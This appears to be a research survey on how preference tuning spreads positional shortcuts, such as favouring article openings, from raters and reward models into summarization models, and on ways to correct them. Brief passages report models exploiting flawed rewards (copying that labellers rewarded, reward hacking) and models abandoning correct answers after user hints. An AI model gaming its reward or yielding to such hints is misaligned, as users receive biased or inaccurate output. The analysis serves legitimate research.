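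Correlation between raters makes the average less precise, which is a different problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where raters in each group share working conditions and their judgements have a correlation of 0.1. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Chance would then typically move the average by about 7 points, which could easily hide a lean of 3 points. Testing the reward model on new labels from the same raters wouldn't expose the lean either, because those labels would have the same lean.

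The correlation and the size of the shift in these examples are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that no one has measured the size of the effect in real RLHF systems. Their paper also offers no direct evidence that stress changes which responses raters prefer, so it contributes only the arithmetic here.

### What the ideal policy leaves out

The formula assumes that the reward model has unlimited data, but a comparison reveals the reward gap for a habit only if exactly one of the two responses has the habit. If a developer draws two responses to each prompt independently, 18 percent of pairs are mixed in this way when 10 percent of responses have the habit, and only 2 percent are when 1 percent do. Mixed pairs are also rare when almost all responses have the habit. The reward that the model learns for the habit may then depend on a few unusual pairs, or on other features that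 happen to go with the habit.

Even with plenty of data, a reward model's preferences can differ from those of its raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data and found that they favoured vague and jargon-filled responses more than people did. If a reward model made a similar error about position, preference optimization could strengthen a positional habit that raters don't reward, or preserve one that they penalize.

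Developers sometimes tune a model in several rounds, using the result of each round as the base policy for the next. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k ideal rounds with the same reward are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. If D/β is 1, three ideal rounds would raise a habit from 10 percent to 69 percent. In the paper's experiments, repeated rounds and a single round with a lower β reached similar scores from the reward model, but the responses from repeated rounds were significantly better by the true reward. How the model is trained can therefore affect the result, although the formula depends only on the reward, the base policy and β.

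The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on news summaries can therefore change how the model summarizes meeting minutes, even if no rater compared summaries of minutes. Rewarding the model for using the opening of news articles could teach it to look for main points or to favour openings everywhere, and we can't tell which from the reward gap measured on news.

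## What happened to positional habits when models were preference-tuned?

In the clearest case, from 2019, preference tuning made a small model far more likely to begin its summaries with the article's opening words. The model also copied much more overall, and its summaries became more accurate, so the raters may have been rewarding accuracy. Most studies of newer models track other habits through training or compare models before and after several kinds of tuning at once.

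### Tuning GPT-2 to summarize

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on people's choices between summaries. Before this, the model had learned only to continue web text. Its task was to summarize CNN/Daily Mail news articles and Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary under the heading TL;DR ("too long; didn't read").

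For each text, a paid labeller chose the best of four summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on about 60,000 of these choices, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to raise the scores of GPT-2's summaries. They kept collecting labels as the policy changed and retrained the reward model 19 times.

They also counted how often a summary began with the same three words as its source. The "preamble" columns cover only news articles with a colon in the first three words, such as "Winner:", and Reddit posts that open with a greeting or a filler word such as "okay."

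| Summaries that begin with the source's first three words | News, all | News, preamble | Reddit, all | Reddit, preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before tuning | 10.4% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| GPT-2 after preference tuning | 77.6% | 1.4% | 28.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 9.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Supervised, then preference tuning | 16.6% | 0% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Human-written references | 5.1% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

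Before any tuning, GPT-2 started with the source's first words about twice as often as the human writers did. Converting the percentages reported by Ziegler and colleagues to odds shows that preference tuning raised the odds of starting this way from 0.12 to 3.5 on news and from 0.013 to 0.39 on Reddit, about a thirtyfold increase in both. The habit ended up much less common on Reddit because it started from a much lower rate.

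The formula multiplies a habit's odds by e^(D/β), where D is the reward gap in favour of the habit, so a factor of 30 means D/β was about 3.4. The researchers set β to 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit, and scaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 across the untuned model's summaries. The reward gap would then be 0.34 standard deviations on news and only 0.10 on Reddit. The real gaps were probably larger, because the formula holds only for ideal training, and the researchers found that their policies fell well short of the ideal on another task.

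### Copying in general, or copying the opening?

A summary that begins with the article's first three words is often a copy, and copying of all kinds increased after preference tuning. The tuned GPT-2 copied whole sentences from the source 98 percent of the time on news and 71 percent on Reddit.

More copying can raise the three-word figure without any new preference for the opening. Suppose GPT-2 copied in 13 percent of its news summaries before tuning, and started at the top of the article in 80 percent of those. It would have begun 10.4 percent of its summaries with the article's first words. If tuning then raised copying to 97 percent and changed nothing else, the figure would become 77.6 percent, and both figures match the reported rates. But the reported rates would also fit if GPT-2 had copied half the time before tuning and started at the top in only 21 percent of those cases, with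 tuning raising both numbers. The paper maps where copied text came from only for the tuned models, so its data don't show how much the preference for the opening grew.

The supervised model, which had learned to imitate the reference summaries, began 9.4 percent of its news summaries with the article's first words, almost the same rate as untuned GPT-2. Preference tuning raised this only to 16.6 percent, which roughly doubled the odds, whereas the odds for GPT-2 tuned without the supervised step rose thirtyfold. On Reddit, the supervised model's odds rose between five and six times. If the labellers had been rewarding the opening words themselves, the two models should have changed by similar amounts, since they started from nearly the same rates.

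More likely, the labellers rewarded copied sentences, and the supervised model had learned to paraphrase. Even after preference tuning, it copied whole sentences only 30 percent of the time on news and 6 percent on Reddit. A paraphrase that shared its first three words with the article probably earned little extra reward.

The tuned model began 77.6 percent of all its news summaries with the article's first three words, but only 1.4 percent when the article opened with a label, so it was not copying whatever came first. Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers" for this reason. They also point out that GPT-2 skipped such preambles before tuning, so the tuned model may not have learned this from the reward model.

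The three-word measure misses some summaries that rely on an article's opening, because a summary can skip the preamble without drawing on anything further down. One article in the dataset begins "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown." A summary that starts with "Simon Wood took home" would count as avoiding the first three words, although all of its content comes from the first sentence.

The setup also favoured early material. The researchers cut each article or post to 500 tokens before anyone summarized it, so no summary could use the end of a long article and no labeller could reward one for doing so.

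### Accuracy and the labellers' choices

The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset for statements that the source didn't support. Untuned GPT-2 wrote 6 accurate summaries out of 30 on each dataset, while the preference-tuned model wrote 29 on news and 26 on Reddit. The supervised model wrote 19 on news and 8 on Reddit, and preference tuning raised these only to 20 and 11. With or without preference tuning, the supervised model often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made them false.

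Copying was the easiest way for a weak model to be accurate. Labellers were told to mark down information that didn't appear in the text, but they weren't told to mark down copying. When untuned GPT-2 copied, it was usually right, so labellers reinforced copying through their choices even if they had no opinion about it.

Ziegler and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete, because their labellers also preferred copied text to human-written summaries. For each comparison they used 1,024 texts and took the majority choice of three labellers.

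| Comparison | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 preferred to the human-written reference | 89% | 97% |
| Tuned GPT-2 preferred to the human-written reference | 84% | 96% |
| Lead-3 preferred to tuned GPT-2 | 60% | 55% |
| Tuned GPT-2 preferred to the supervised and tuned version | 74% | 80% |

The third row is the most informative about position. Both sides consist largely of copied sentences, and the researchers truncated lead-3 in the same way as the model's summaries, so neither copying nor length should matter much. Lead-3 still won, by more than chance would explain. The labellers may have mildly preferred the opening. They may also have judged correctly that the opening usually summarizes a news article better, or liked that three consecutive sentences read more smoothly than sentences from different places. Comparing lead-3 with three consecutive sentences from later in the article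 would have helped separate these explanations.

The researchers had doubts about the labels. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another about 61 percent of the time but with the labellers only around 40 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 25 percent. The researchers suspected that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, which is much faster than judging whether it covers the main points. Because new labels arrived throughout training, they didn't notice the problem in time to correct it.

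A labeller who works this way could end up preferring early sentences even with no view about where the news belongs, because a copied sentence is quickest to check when it is at the top of the article. This is a guess, since the study didn't record how labellers read.

### Better-supervised labellers

Several of the same researchers tried again a year later and supervised their labellers much more closely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained labellers with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. They also collected labels in large batches, which left time to check quality between rounds. When choosing between two summaries, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent agreement among the researchers themselves.

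These labellers still preferred lead-3 to the references on CNN/Daily Mail, giving it an average of 6.23 on a scale of 1 to 7, against 5.54 for the references. This was partly because lead-3 summaries were longer, averaging 475 characters to the references' 314. Among lead-3 summaries, every extra 100 characters went with a score about 0.34 points higher. Adjusting for the 161-character difference would lower lead-3's score to an estimated 5.68, removing about four fifths of its advantage.

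Stiennon and colleagues examined a sample of 143 comparisons to check whether the labellers had made a mistake. In 20 of them, the labellers had scored lead-3 at least three points above the reference. Thirteen of these 20 references left out a key point of the article, often because the news site had written its highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten contained information that wasn't in the article, which a labeller could only regard as invented. The researchers concluded that the labellers' judgements were reasonable.

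This is good evidence of sound judgement in the most lopsided cases. The researchers relied partly on the labellers' own explanations, and people can convincingly explain choices they never made. But anyone can check a missing headline fact or an invented detail against the article.

The evidence is weaker for the other comparisons, where the margins are smaller and a bias toward the opening could explain a larger share of them. The researchers could also have shared the labellers' bias without knowing it. Someone who expects the key points in the first three sentences will quickly notice when a reference summary omits one of them, but may not notice when lead-3 omits an important point from the twentieth sentence.

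Lead-3 also looks good partly because it was compared with something so poor. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on CNN/Daily Mail's references, wrote summaries of 316 characters and scored 5.92, higher than the 5.68 estimated for lead-3 at nearly the same length. If the labellers had strongly favoured an article's opening for its own sake, lead-3 should have scored higher. But T5 also copied extensively, so some of what they liked in its summaries may have come from the opening.

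The results changed more on Reddit. In the 2019 study, labellers preferred a post's first three sentences to its author's own summary 97 percent of the time, whereas Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying methods did poorly with their labellers. Their references were better because they had filtered the posts and summaries for quality, but closer supervision probably contributed to the change too. Under careful supervision, labellers still preferred openings on news, where the opening is often a good summary, but this preference seems to have faded on Reddit, where posts follow no such convention.

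### What the second reward model learned

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on artificial summaries of Reddit posts. One set copied the first three sentences of each post, and another copied three random sentences in their original order. Comparing the two comes close to measuring how much the reward models favor a post's opening. The table shows how often each kind of summary beat the human-written reference.

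| Artificial summary | Smaller reward model (1.3 billion parameters) | Larger reward model (6.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 37.0% | 43.6% |
| Three random sentences | 30.5% | 40.5% |
| First two sentences | 29.0% | 26.2% |

For the larger reward model, taking the sentences from the opening instead of from random places raised the win rate by only 3 points, while dropping the third sentence lowered it by 17 points. Length, or the extra content that comes with it, mattered much more than position. In the smaller reward model, the two effects were about equal. These results give little sign of a strong preference for openings, though the researchers didn't compare opening sentences directly with random ones, and a reward model trained on news summaries might have behaved differently.

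The results do suggest another positional habit, which is keeping to the order of the source. In 75.5 percent of cases, the larger reward model preferred the first three sentences in their original order to the same sentences shuffled. For randomly chosen sentences, it preferred the original order in 76.1 percent of cases. Rewarding that order could teach a policy to follow the source from beginning to end, which current models do more closely than human summarizers. But shuffled sentences are often confusing, so the reward model may have been responding to coherence.

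Preference tuning didn't cause another surge of copying. The next table shows how much each model copied from the source, measured by the longest series of word pairs that the summary and the source share in the same order. All the preference-tuned models started from supervised ones.

| Model and source | Pretrained only | Supervised | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, Reddit | 66.7% | 49.0% | 53.3% |
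| 6.7 billion parameters, Reddit | 61.4% | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, news | 76.3% | 59.5% | 64.8% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, news | 76.2% | 56.9% | 51.2% |

Copying rose a little in the smaller model and fell a little in the larger one. A larger model can paraphrase with fewer mistakes, so it can be accurate with less copying. That would fit the accuracy explanation of the 2019 results, although two model sizes aren't enough to establish it. The copying figures also don't identify which part of the source the wording came from, so they can't show whether the larger model relied less on openings.

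### Habits followed from stage to stage

Some developers now release a copy of a model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when a habit appears. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein used such copies of Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (June 2026). They gave each model a question and a passage. In two of their three datasets, the passage contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. They counted an answer as correct if it followed the passage.

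They then asked which features of a passage predicted whether the model would follow it. They measured the chance that a passage the model followed scored higher on a given feature than a passage it didn't follow. A value of 0.5 means the feature makes no difference. During supervised fine-tuning, the value for word overlap with the question rose in every model. The models also became more likely to follow fluent passages and short ones. They didn't become more accurate as a result, which suggests they had learned to use these features as shortcuts.

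DPO returned the sensitivities in Llama-3.2-1B to roughly where they had been before supervised fine-tuning, but it strengthened the sensitivity to word overlap in Llama-3.1-8B. The two models had trained on different preference data. In the 8B model's data, preferred responses had an average overlap score of 0.192 and rejected ones 0.161, while in the 1B model's data the scores were almost equal, at 0.158 and 0.150. Wangsajaya and colleagues found that the direction of a sensitivity after DPO broadly followed the difference between preferred and rejected responses, though less consistently on a fact-checking dataset.

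The theory of preference tuning predicts this. The comparison is limited because the models differ in size as well as data, and nobody swapped the datasets between them. Wangsajaya and colleagues did not measure position. Their result suggests that DPO could strengthen or weaken a positional habit depending on the preference pairs, but that would still need testing.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a similar dependence on data in two larger OLMo models. The habit it tracked, again unrelated to position, was a preference for harmless options. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this preference stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at DPO. In OLMo 3 32B Think, which went through the same sequence of stages, it stayed near its original level throughout, so DPO evidently doesn't create the preference by itself. The Instruct model's preference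 data ranked chat responses, while the Think model's data contrasted strong and weak reasoning.

Tuning may also make models more repetitive in general. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo-3-7B thousands of questions with many acceptable answers, such as a request to name a random popular butterfly. The model gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 attempts for 17.8 percent of questions after pretraining, 35.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2 percent after DPO and 51.5 percent after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

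Most of the added repetition depended on how the researchers phrased the question. The share of questions with a favourite answer that survived rewording rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent. The same general narrowing might strengthen a summarizer's existing bias toward the openings of articles, even if raters have no opinion about position. But this is only a possibility, because choosing a butterfly is a very different task from choosing what matters in an article.

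### Do biases come mainly from pretraining?

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, argue that a model's cognitive biases depend more on its pretraining than on its fine-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on the instruction dataset its own developers had used and on the other model's. They repeated each run three times with different random seeds and scored the fine-tuned models on 32 biases, such as loss aversion and stereotyping.

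Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03, so even the pretraining groups overlapped a lot. Pretraining also mattered more in Llama-2 and Mistral models that others had fine-tuned. T5 and OLMo, the models in the main experiment, have different architectures, so grouping them by pretraining also groups them by architecture.

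None of the 32 biases concerns order. Anchoring comes closest, because Itzhak and colleagues describe it as over-reliance on initial information, but their test adds a number to the question without reordering anything. In one example, the model has to decide what share of a company's testing equipment to set aside for a new procedure, and the biased version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74 percent. A model could resist such suggestions and still favour the first paragraph of an article.

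The study also covers instruction tuning, not preference tuning, and its datasets weren't designed to change the biases it measured. Training aimed at a particular bias can have a much larger effect, as the retriever experiment showed.

Itzhak and colleagues tuned OLMo three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the model's scores for preferring the status quo were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Most biases varied less than this, but comparing one base model with one tuned version can give a misleading picture of what tuning does.

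### Position bias before and after tuning

"Lost in the Middle" also tested whether instruction tuning had caused models to do best when the answer was at the start or end of the input. Instruction data often put the task at the start of the prompt, which might teach a model to pay more attention to the beginning. The paper compared MPT-30B with its fine-tuned version, MPT-30B-Instruct, on the same 20-passage test, and both models showed the pattern. The gap between the best and worst positions was nearly 10 points in the base model and about 4 in the tuned one.

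They made the same comparison with Llama-2, whose chat versions had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Tuning reduced the gap from 20 points to 10 in the 13-billion-parameter model but made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly favoured the end both before and after tuning.

So tuning did not create the U-shape in these models, and two of them had a smaller gap after tuning. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of raters, because MPT-30B-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning and the Llama-2 comparison combines supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning. The questions also had correct answers, so any training that made the models better at finding and using information could have reduced the gap. Raters who read only the opening could still push summaries in a different direction.

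A newer study of how open models keep track of order, *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (October 2026), compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on short lists of facts. The researchers edited a model's internal activity to make it pick out a fact by its place in the list, then measured how often the edit worked.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.3% | 69.6% |
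| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.0% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.6% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.9% | 54.8% |

The base models could already locate facts by order of mention, and tuning substantially changed this ability only in Llama. Models need it for many legitimate tasks, such as answering a question about the second item in a list. The ability makes a positional habit possible, but it is not itself a positional habit.

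The prompt's format had a larger effect in one of the Qwen models, the tuned Qwen2.5-3B. The edit worked 72.2 percent of the time with a plain prompt but only 48.0 percent in the model's usual chat format. Comparing the base model in plain text with the tuned one in chat format would have made a difference that came mostly from the format look like an effect of tuning.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) show in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that comparing base and tuned models in chat format can be misleading. They studied how often models abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." In chat format, tuned models seemed more easily swayed than their base versions in four of six model families. But most of the base models could barely answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When the researchers tested both versions in plain text, the increase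 disappeared or reversed in three of those four families.

Worked examples can show a base model what the task is, but they create another problem for tests of position. Li and colleagues point out that the examples may favour one position if their correct answers are unevenly spread over the options. A preference produced by the prompt can then look as if it came from the model.

Gupta and colleagues also found that changes late in training can't always be due to raters. In the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models, the effect of hints grew in 12 of 13 tests between DPO and the final stage, which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and didn't involve raters. If a finished model shows more position bias than its base version, its developers would need to test each stage separately before attributing the increase to human preferences.

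### No direct test of raters' positional bias

None of the studies discussed here deliberately varies raters' positional bias and measures the resulting policy. In such an experiment, two groups of raters would label the same pairs of summaries, one after reading only the beginning of each source and the other after reading all of it. The researchers would then tune a separate copy of the same model on each group's labels and run a relocation test on both copies.

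Some studies cover one part of this chain. *One Bias After Another* found position bias in reward models and argues that preference tuning could pass it on to policies, but doesn't measure whether it does. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomizes the order of responses when collecting rewards and says that this reduces position bias in the trained policy, but the tests it reports are of judges. One judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following benchmark in one response order and 29.6 in another. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a judge initially favoured the second response but moved towards an even split as it trained. Both papers also deal with slot position, not source position.

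The two OpenAI summarization projects come closest to a comparison between groups of raters. They used similar texts and training methods, but the 2019 labellers were loosely supervised and the 2020 labellers closely supervised. Heavy copying appeared only in the 2019 project. However, the later models were also larger, started from supervised fine-tuning and learned from labels collected in batches. The starting point alone could account for much of the difference. In the 2019 project, with labellers from the same contractor, the model preference-tuned from untuned GPT-2 copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit, compared with 6 percent for the one tuned from the supervised model.

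## What can correct a positional shortcut that raters share?

Collecting more labels from raters who all skip the end of an article won't correct their shared mistake. Randomizing the order of responses cancels most slot bias, but it doesn't correct bias from where information appears in the source or within a response. Some remedies for those biases don't involve raters, while others record what raters read or change their task.

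### Answers written from a short extract

In *LongPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) produced preference labels without raters. They cut random chunks of up to 32,000 tokens from documents of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, and a model that handled short texts well wrote an instruction about each chunk. The model then followed each instruction twice, once with only the chunk and once with the whole document. They labelled the response based on the chunk as preferred and the other as rejected, then trained the model to favour the preferred response when it had the whole document.

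For example, the chunk could be the last two sentences of the second Tarnford version, and the instruction could ask what the council decided. Given only those two sentences, the model will almost certainly mention the pool closure. Given the whole item, it might write about the heating bill instead, and training would treat that as the worse answer. The chunk's place in the document can't affect the preferred answer, because the model wrote that answer without the rest of the document.

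LongPO also changes the comparison with the base policy. Ordinary DPO gives both policies the long document, which the base policy handles badly. LongPO gives the base policy only the chunk, so training compares

$$\log\frac{\pi(y \mid \text{whole document})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid \text{chunk})}$$

for the preferred and rejected responses. The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small open model. ∞Bench uses inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, and RULER tests retrieval, tracking and question answering at several lengths.

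| Mistral-7B | ∞Bench, average | ∞Bench, summarization only | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.8 | 22.1 | 66.4 |
| SFT on the preferred responses | 30.0 | 23.4 | 73.2 |
| DPO | 25.6 | 15.2 | 65.6 |
| LongPO | 39.3 | 27.1 | 86.1 |

LongPO and DPO used the same preferred and rejected responses, so LongPO's advantage comes from the changed comparison with the base policy. Labels that don't depend on position were not enough on their own, and DPO made the summaries worse.

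Chen and colleagues don't report scores by the position of the relevant information, so their results show that the model used long documents better, but not that its position bias fell. They also assume that the chunk always gives the better answer, which is false if a later passage reports that the council reversed its vote. Summaries pose a bigger problem, because someone still has to decide which part of the document matters most and can't tell that from a response about one chunk.

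The method addresses source position and needs no human labels, but at the reported training speed, one pass through the 45,000 examples would take eight GPUs roughly one to two weeks. Because the chunks come from random places, training does not teach the model to favour openings, so it could also weaken that tendency, which is useful for news.

### Checkable answers placed anywhere

Training can also use questions whose correct answers are known and place the evidence at varying positions. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) took 128-token segments of news text and had GPT-4-Turbo write a question and answer about each one. They then shuffled each segment among random others to make an input of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They made 1.1 million examples this way, and 300,000 more with questions that required several segments to answer.

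Supervised fine-tuning on this data, mixed with some shorter examples, reduced Mistral-7B's gap between its best and worst positions from 56.2 points to 13.9, averaged over three retrieval tests. The training took about 300 GPU days. The model also improved at answering questions that combine several documents, from 42.4 to 62.1 on one benchmark. But its ROUGE-L scores on three summarization benchmarks rose by only 0.1 to 0.5 points. ROUGE could have missed an improvement, but the result fits the earlier distinction between finding a fact and judging its importance.

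More recent work needs far fewer examples. In *LongCrafter*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 2,000 examples in which each step of the answer quotes its evidence. Both models then found the right document almost perfectly at all five positions tested in a list of 20. When trained on 2,000 examples from another dataset, one of the models fell to about 40 percent when the evidence came late. A stronger model had to write the *LongCrafter* examples, so the method takes more resources than training on 2,000 examples alone. Yuan and colleagues also found that removing the quotations lowered average benchmark scores by 4 to 5 points, but they don't report the effect by position.

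Reinforcement learning can use checkable answers too, but rewarding only the final answer may teach a model little about where to look. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) explain why in *LongRLVR*. If an answer requires three passages, and the model picks each of them 10 percent of the time, independently, then picking any one of them helps only when the model also picks the other two. That happens once in 100 attempts, so the model almost never gets credit for finding that passage.

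They have the model list the passages it relies on before answering, and they reward it for each correct passage. On RULER's questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.2 before training, 73.2 after training with a reward for answers alone, and 88.9 with both rewards. They don't report scores by position either. A rater's overall verdict on a summary has the same weakness as the answer reward.

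Current models may have little left to gain from this kind of training on short inputs, because Li and colleagues found gaps of only 2 or 3 points for the larger models in English. Summaries offer more room for improvement, but they have no single correct answer to check.

### Requiring the same answer after a move

The answers a model gives when the relevant document is in its best position can be used to train it for worse positions. In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) put the document containing the answer first among 20 and recorded the model's response, along with the probability it gave each possible next token. They then moved the document elsewhere and trained the model to give the same probabilities. This is distillation, which trains one model to match the probabilities of another, called the teacher. Here the teacher is the original model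 with the answer document placed first.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen1.5-7B-Chat answered correctly, by the position of the answer document.

| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 |
| Distillation alone | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| With more weight on harder positions | 64.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 67.4 |
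| Also protecting the first position | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 |

Distillation alone lowered the model's score by 12 points when the answer came first. Wang, Xiong and colleagues recovered most of those points by adding a loss term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour at the first position.

Whether the full method helps in practice depends on how often the answer comes first. If it comes first in 80 percent of questions, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four positions, the original model gets 70.5 percent right and the corrected one 69.5. The corrected model does better only if the answer comes first in less than about 73 percent of questions, and a good search engine could put it first more often than that. The trade-off was smaller in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the gap between positions fell from 7.0 points to 3.8 with no loss of accuracy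 when the answer came first.

Training on only 250 examples brought Mistral-7B to an average of 70.2 percent, close to its result in the main experiment. But applying the method to summaries requires a reliable teacher. A model that summarized both Tarnford versions as "residents discussed a heating bill" would be consistent but wrong both times. For most news articles, the summary of the original version could be the teacher for rearranged versions, because the journalist put the main point first. For an article with a slow opening, this would teach the model to report the wrong point wherever it appears in the article.

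Another approach changes the position numbers a model receives but not the text. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffle the Context*, picked a random point in each training text and raised the position numbers of everything after it, as if there were a gap in the text. They trained the model to make the same predictions with and without the gap. This raised Llama-3-8B's RULER score at 64,000 tokens from 57.3 to 69.3, but each training step took about 1.6 times as long. The opening still comes first after the shift, so the method may do little about lead bias.

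The paper's other experiments show that removing too much position information can lower scores. In a shorter training run, the ordinary method scored 47.9 and the gap method 59.2. Scrambling the order of large blocks of position numbers gave 46.2, and removing position information from the altered copy gave only 29.5. Models need order to understand text, so a correction has to stop them from misusing position while keeping position information available.

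Shuffling documents at inference time changes which document benefits from the bias but doesn't remove it. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), the first of four pieces of evidence still contributed 59 percent of the total influence on Llama-3.1-8B's answers after shuffling. Balancing positions on average can also hide the problem. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) found that giving items equal exposure across positions doesn't necessarily make a model's rankings consistent.

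To correct a shared preference for one slot, developers can train an AI judge on both orders of the same pair. *R³-SQL* (2026), which trains a model to choose between database queries, gives no reward for a wrong choice, 1 for a correct one and 1.5 for a choice that is correct in both orders. The reward has to depend on correctness, because a judge could also be consistent by always choosing the longer answer. The measured gains are modest. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) raised one judge's consistency from 80.6 to 83.1 percent by rewarding agreement between orders. In *ConsistRM* (2026), consistency training improved a reward model's score across both orders by 5.3 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. Training on both orders roughly doubles the number of judgements and does not correct a shared preference for the source's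 opening.

### Correcting for what people looked at

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks, because people often don't look at the lower results. A standard correction, inverse-propensity weighting, assumes that people click on a result only if they examine it and find it relevant:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examined}) \times P(\text{relevant})$$

The search engine divides each click by the chance that someone examined a result at that rank. Suppose 1,000 people make the same search, 80 percent examine the first result, and 20 percent examine the fifth. The first gets 240 clicks and the fifth gets 100. Each click on the first counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, for a total of 300. Each click on the fifth counts as 1/0.2, or 5, for a total of 500. The fifth result is therefore more relevant, although it got fewer than half as many clicks.

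Engineers can estimate how often people examine each rank by randomly swapping results and comparing the clicks. These estimates have to be accurate. If 40 percent of people had actually examined the fifth result, its total would be only 250 and the first result would win. Large weights also magnify random variation in clicks, which would typically move the fifth result's total by about 47 and the first's by 17.

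Dividing error counts by reading rates could correct for position within a response if raters marked each error they noticed. Suppose they mark 57 errors in first sentences, which they read 95 percent of the time, and 36 in last sentences, which they read 60 percent of the time. The corrected count is 60 for each.

Ordinary preference labels are harder to correct than clicks on search results, because each label is a single choice between two whole responses. A search result that nobody examines gets no click, but a rater who stops before the eighth sentence of an article still chooses a summary on other grounds. Developers could keep only the choices of raters who read that sentence, and give those choices more weight on long articles, where fewer raters get that far. This selection could add its own bias, because raters who read on may be unusually careful, and people tend to finish responses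 they already like. Reweighting also cannot help if nobody reads the eighth sentence, because then no label reflects what it says.

Some reward models already use information about how people read. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model estimates of how long people would look at each word, and reported accuracy gains of more than 10 percent in predicting preferences. In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) improved on this by spreading each word's estimated reading time over its neighbours, since readers also take in text beside the word they are looking at. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 68.4 to 74.7 percent with one way of adding the estimates, and from 70.3 to 71.9 percent with another.

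In both studies, another model predicted the gaze data from the text. This keeps the cost low, but the predictions can't show that a particular rater skipped the last paragraph. The reward models also learn to predict raters' choices, including the mistaken ones. If raters overlook the pool closure, a reward model that predicts their choices more accurately will repeat that error more closely.

Recorded reading could help correct the bias if developers used it differently. They could fit a score

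$$r = \sum_i e_i v_i$$

where v is the value of sentence i, and e is 1 if the rater read that sentence and 0 otherwise. When scoring new responses, they would set every e to 1, as if the rater had read everything. This resembles estimating a slot bonus and then leaving it out of the score. It would keep a valid preference for strong openings, because a valuable first sentence would still have a high v. But it would require mouse or eye tracking, and enough raters would have to read every part.

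### Changing the rating task

Developers could instead give raters a task that they can't complete from the opening alone, such as identifying the most important fact in the last third of an article. Asking a more specific question isn't always enough. When Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers directly whether responses misrepresented the request, the crowdworkers still found far fewer problems than the researchers did. Raters can still answer such a question without reading to the end.

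Asking questions about each part would take longer and could overcorrect. If a summary had to cover each third equally, the first Tarnford version would need a sentence about the mayor thanking the speakers. Developers would have to collect facts from every part without assuming the parts matter equally.

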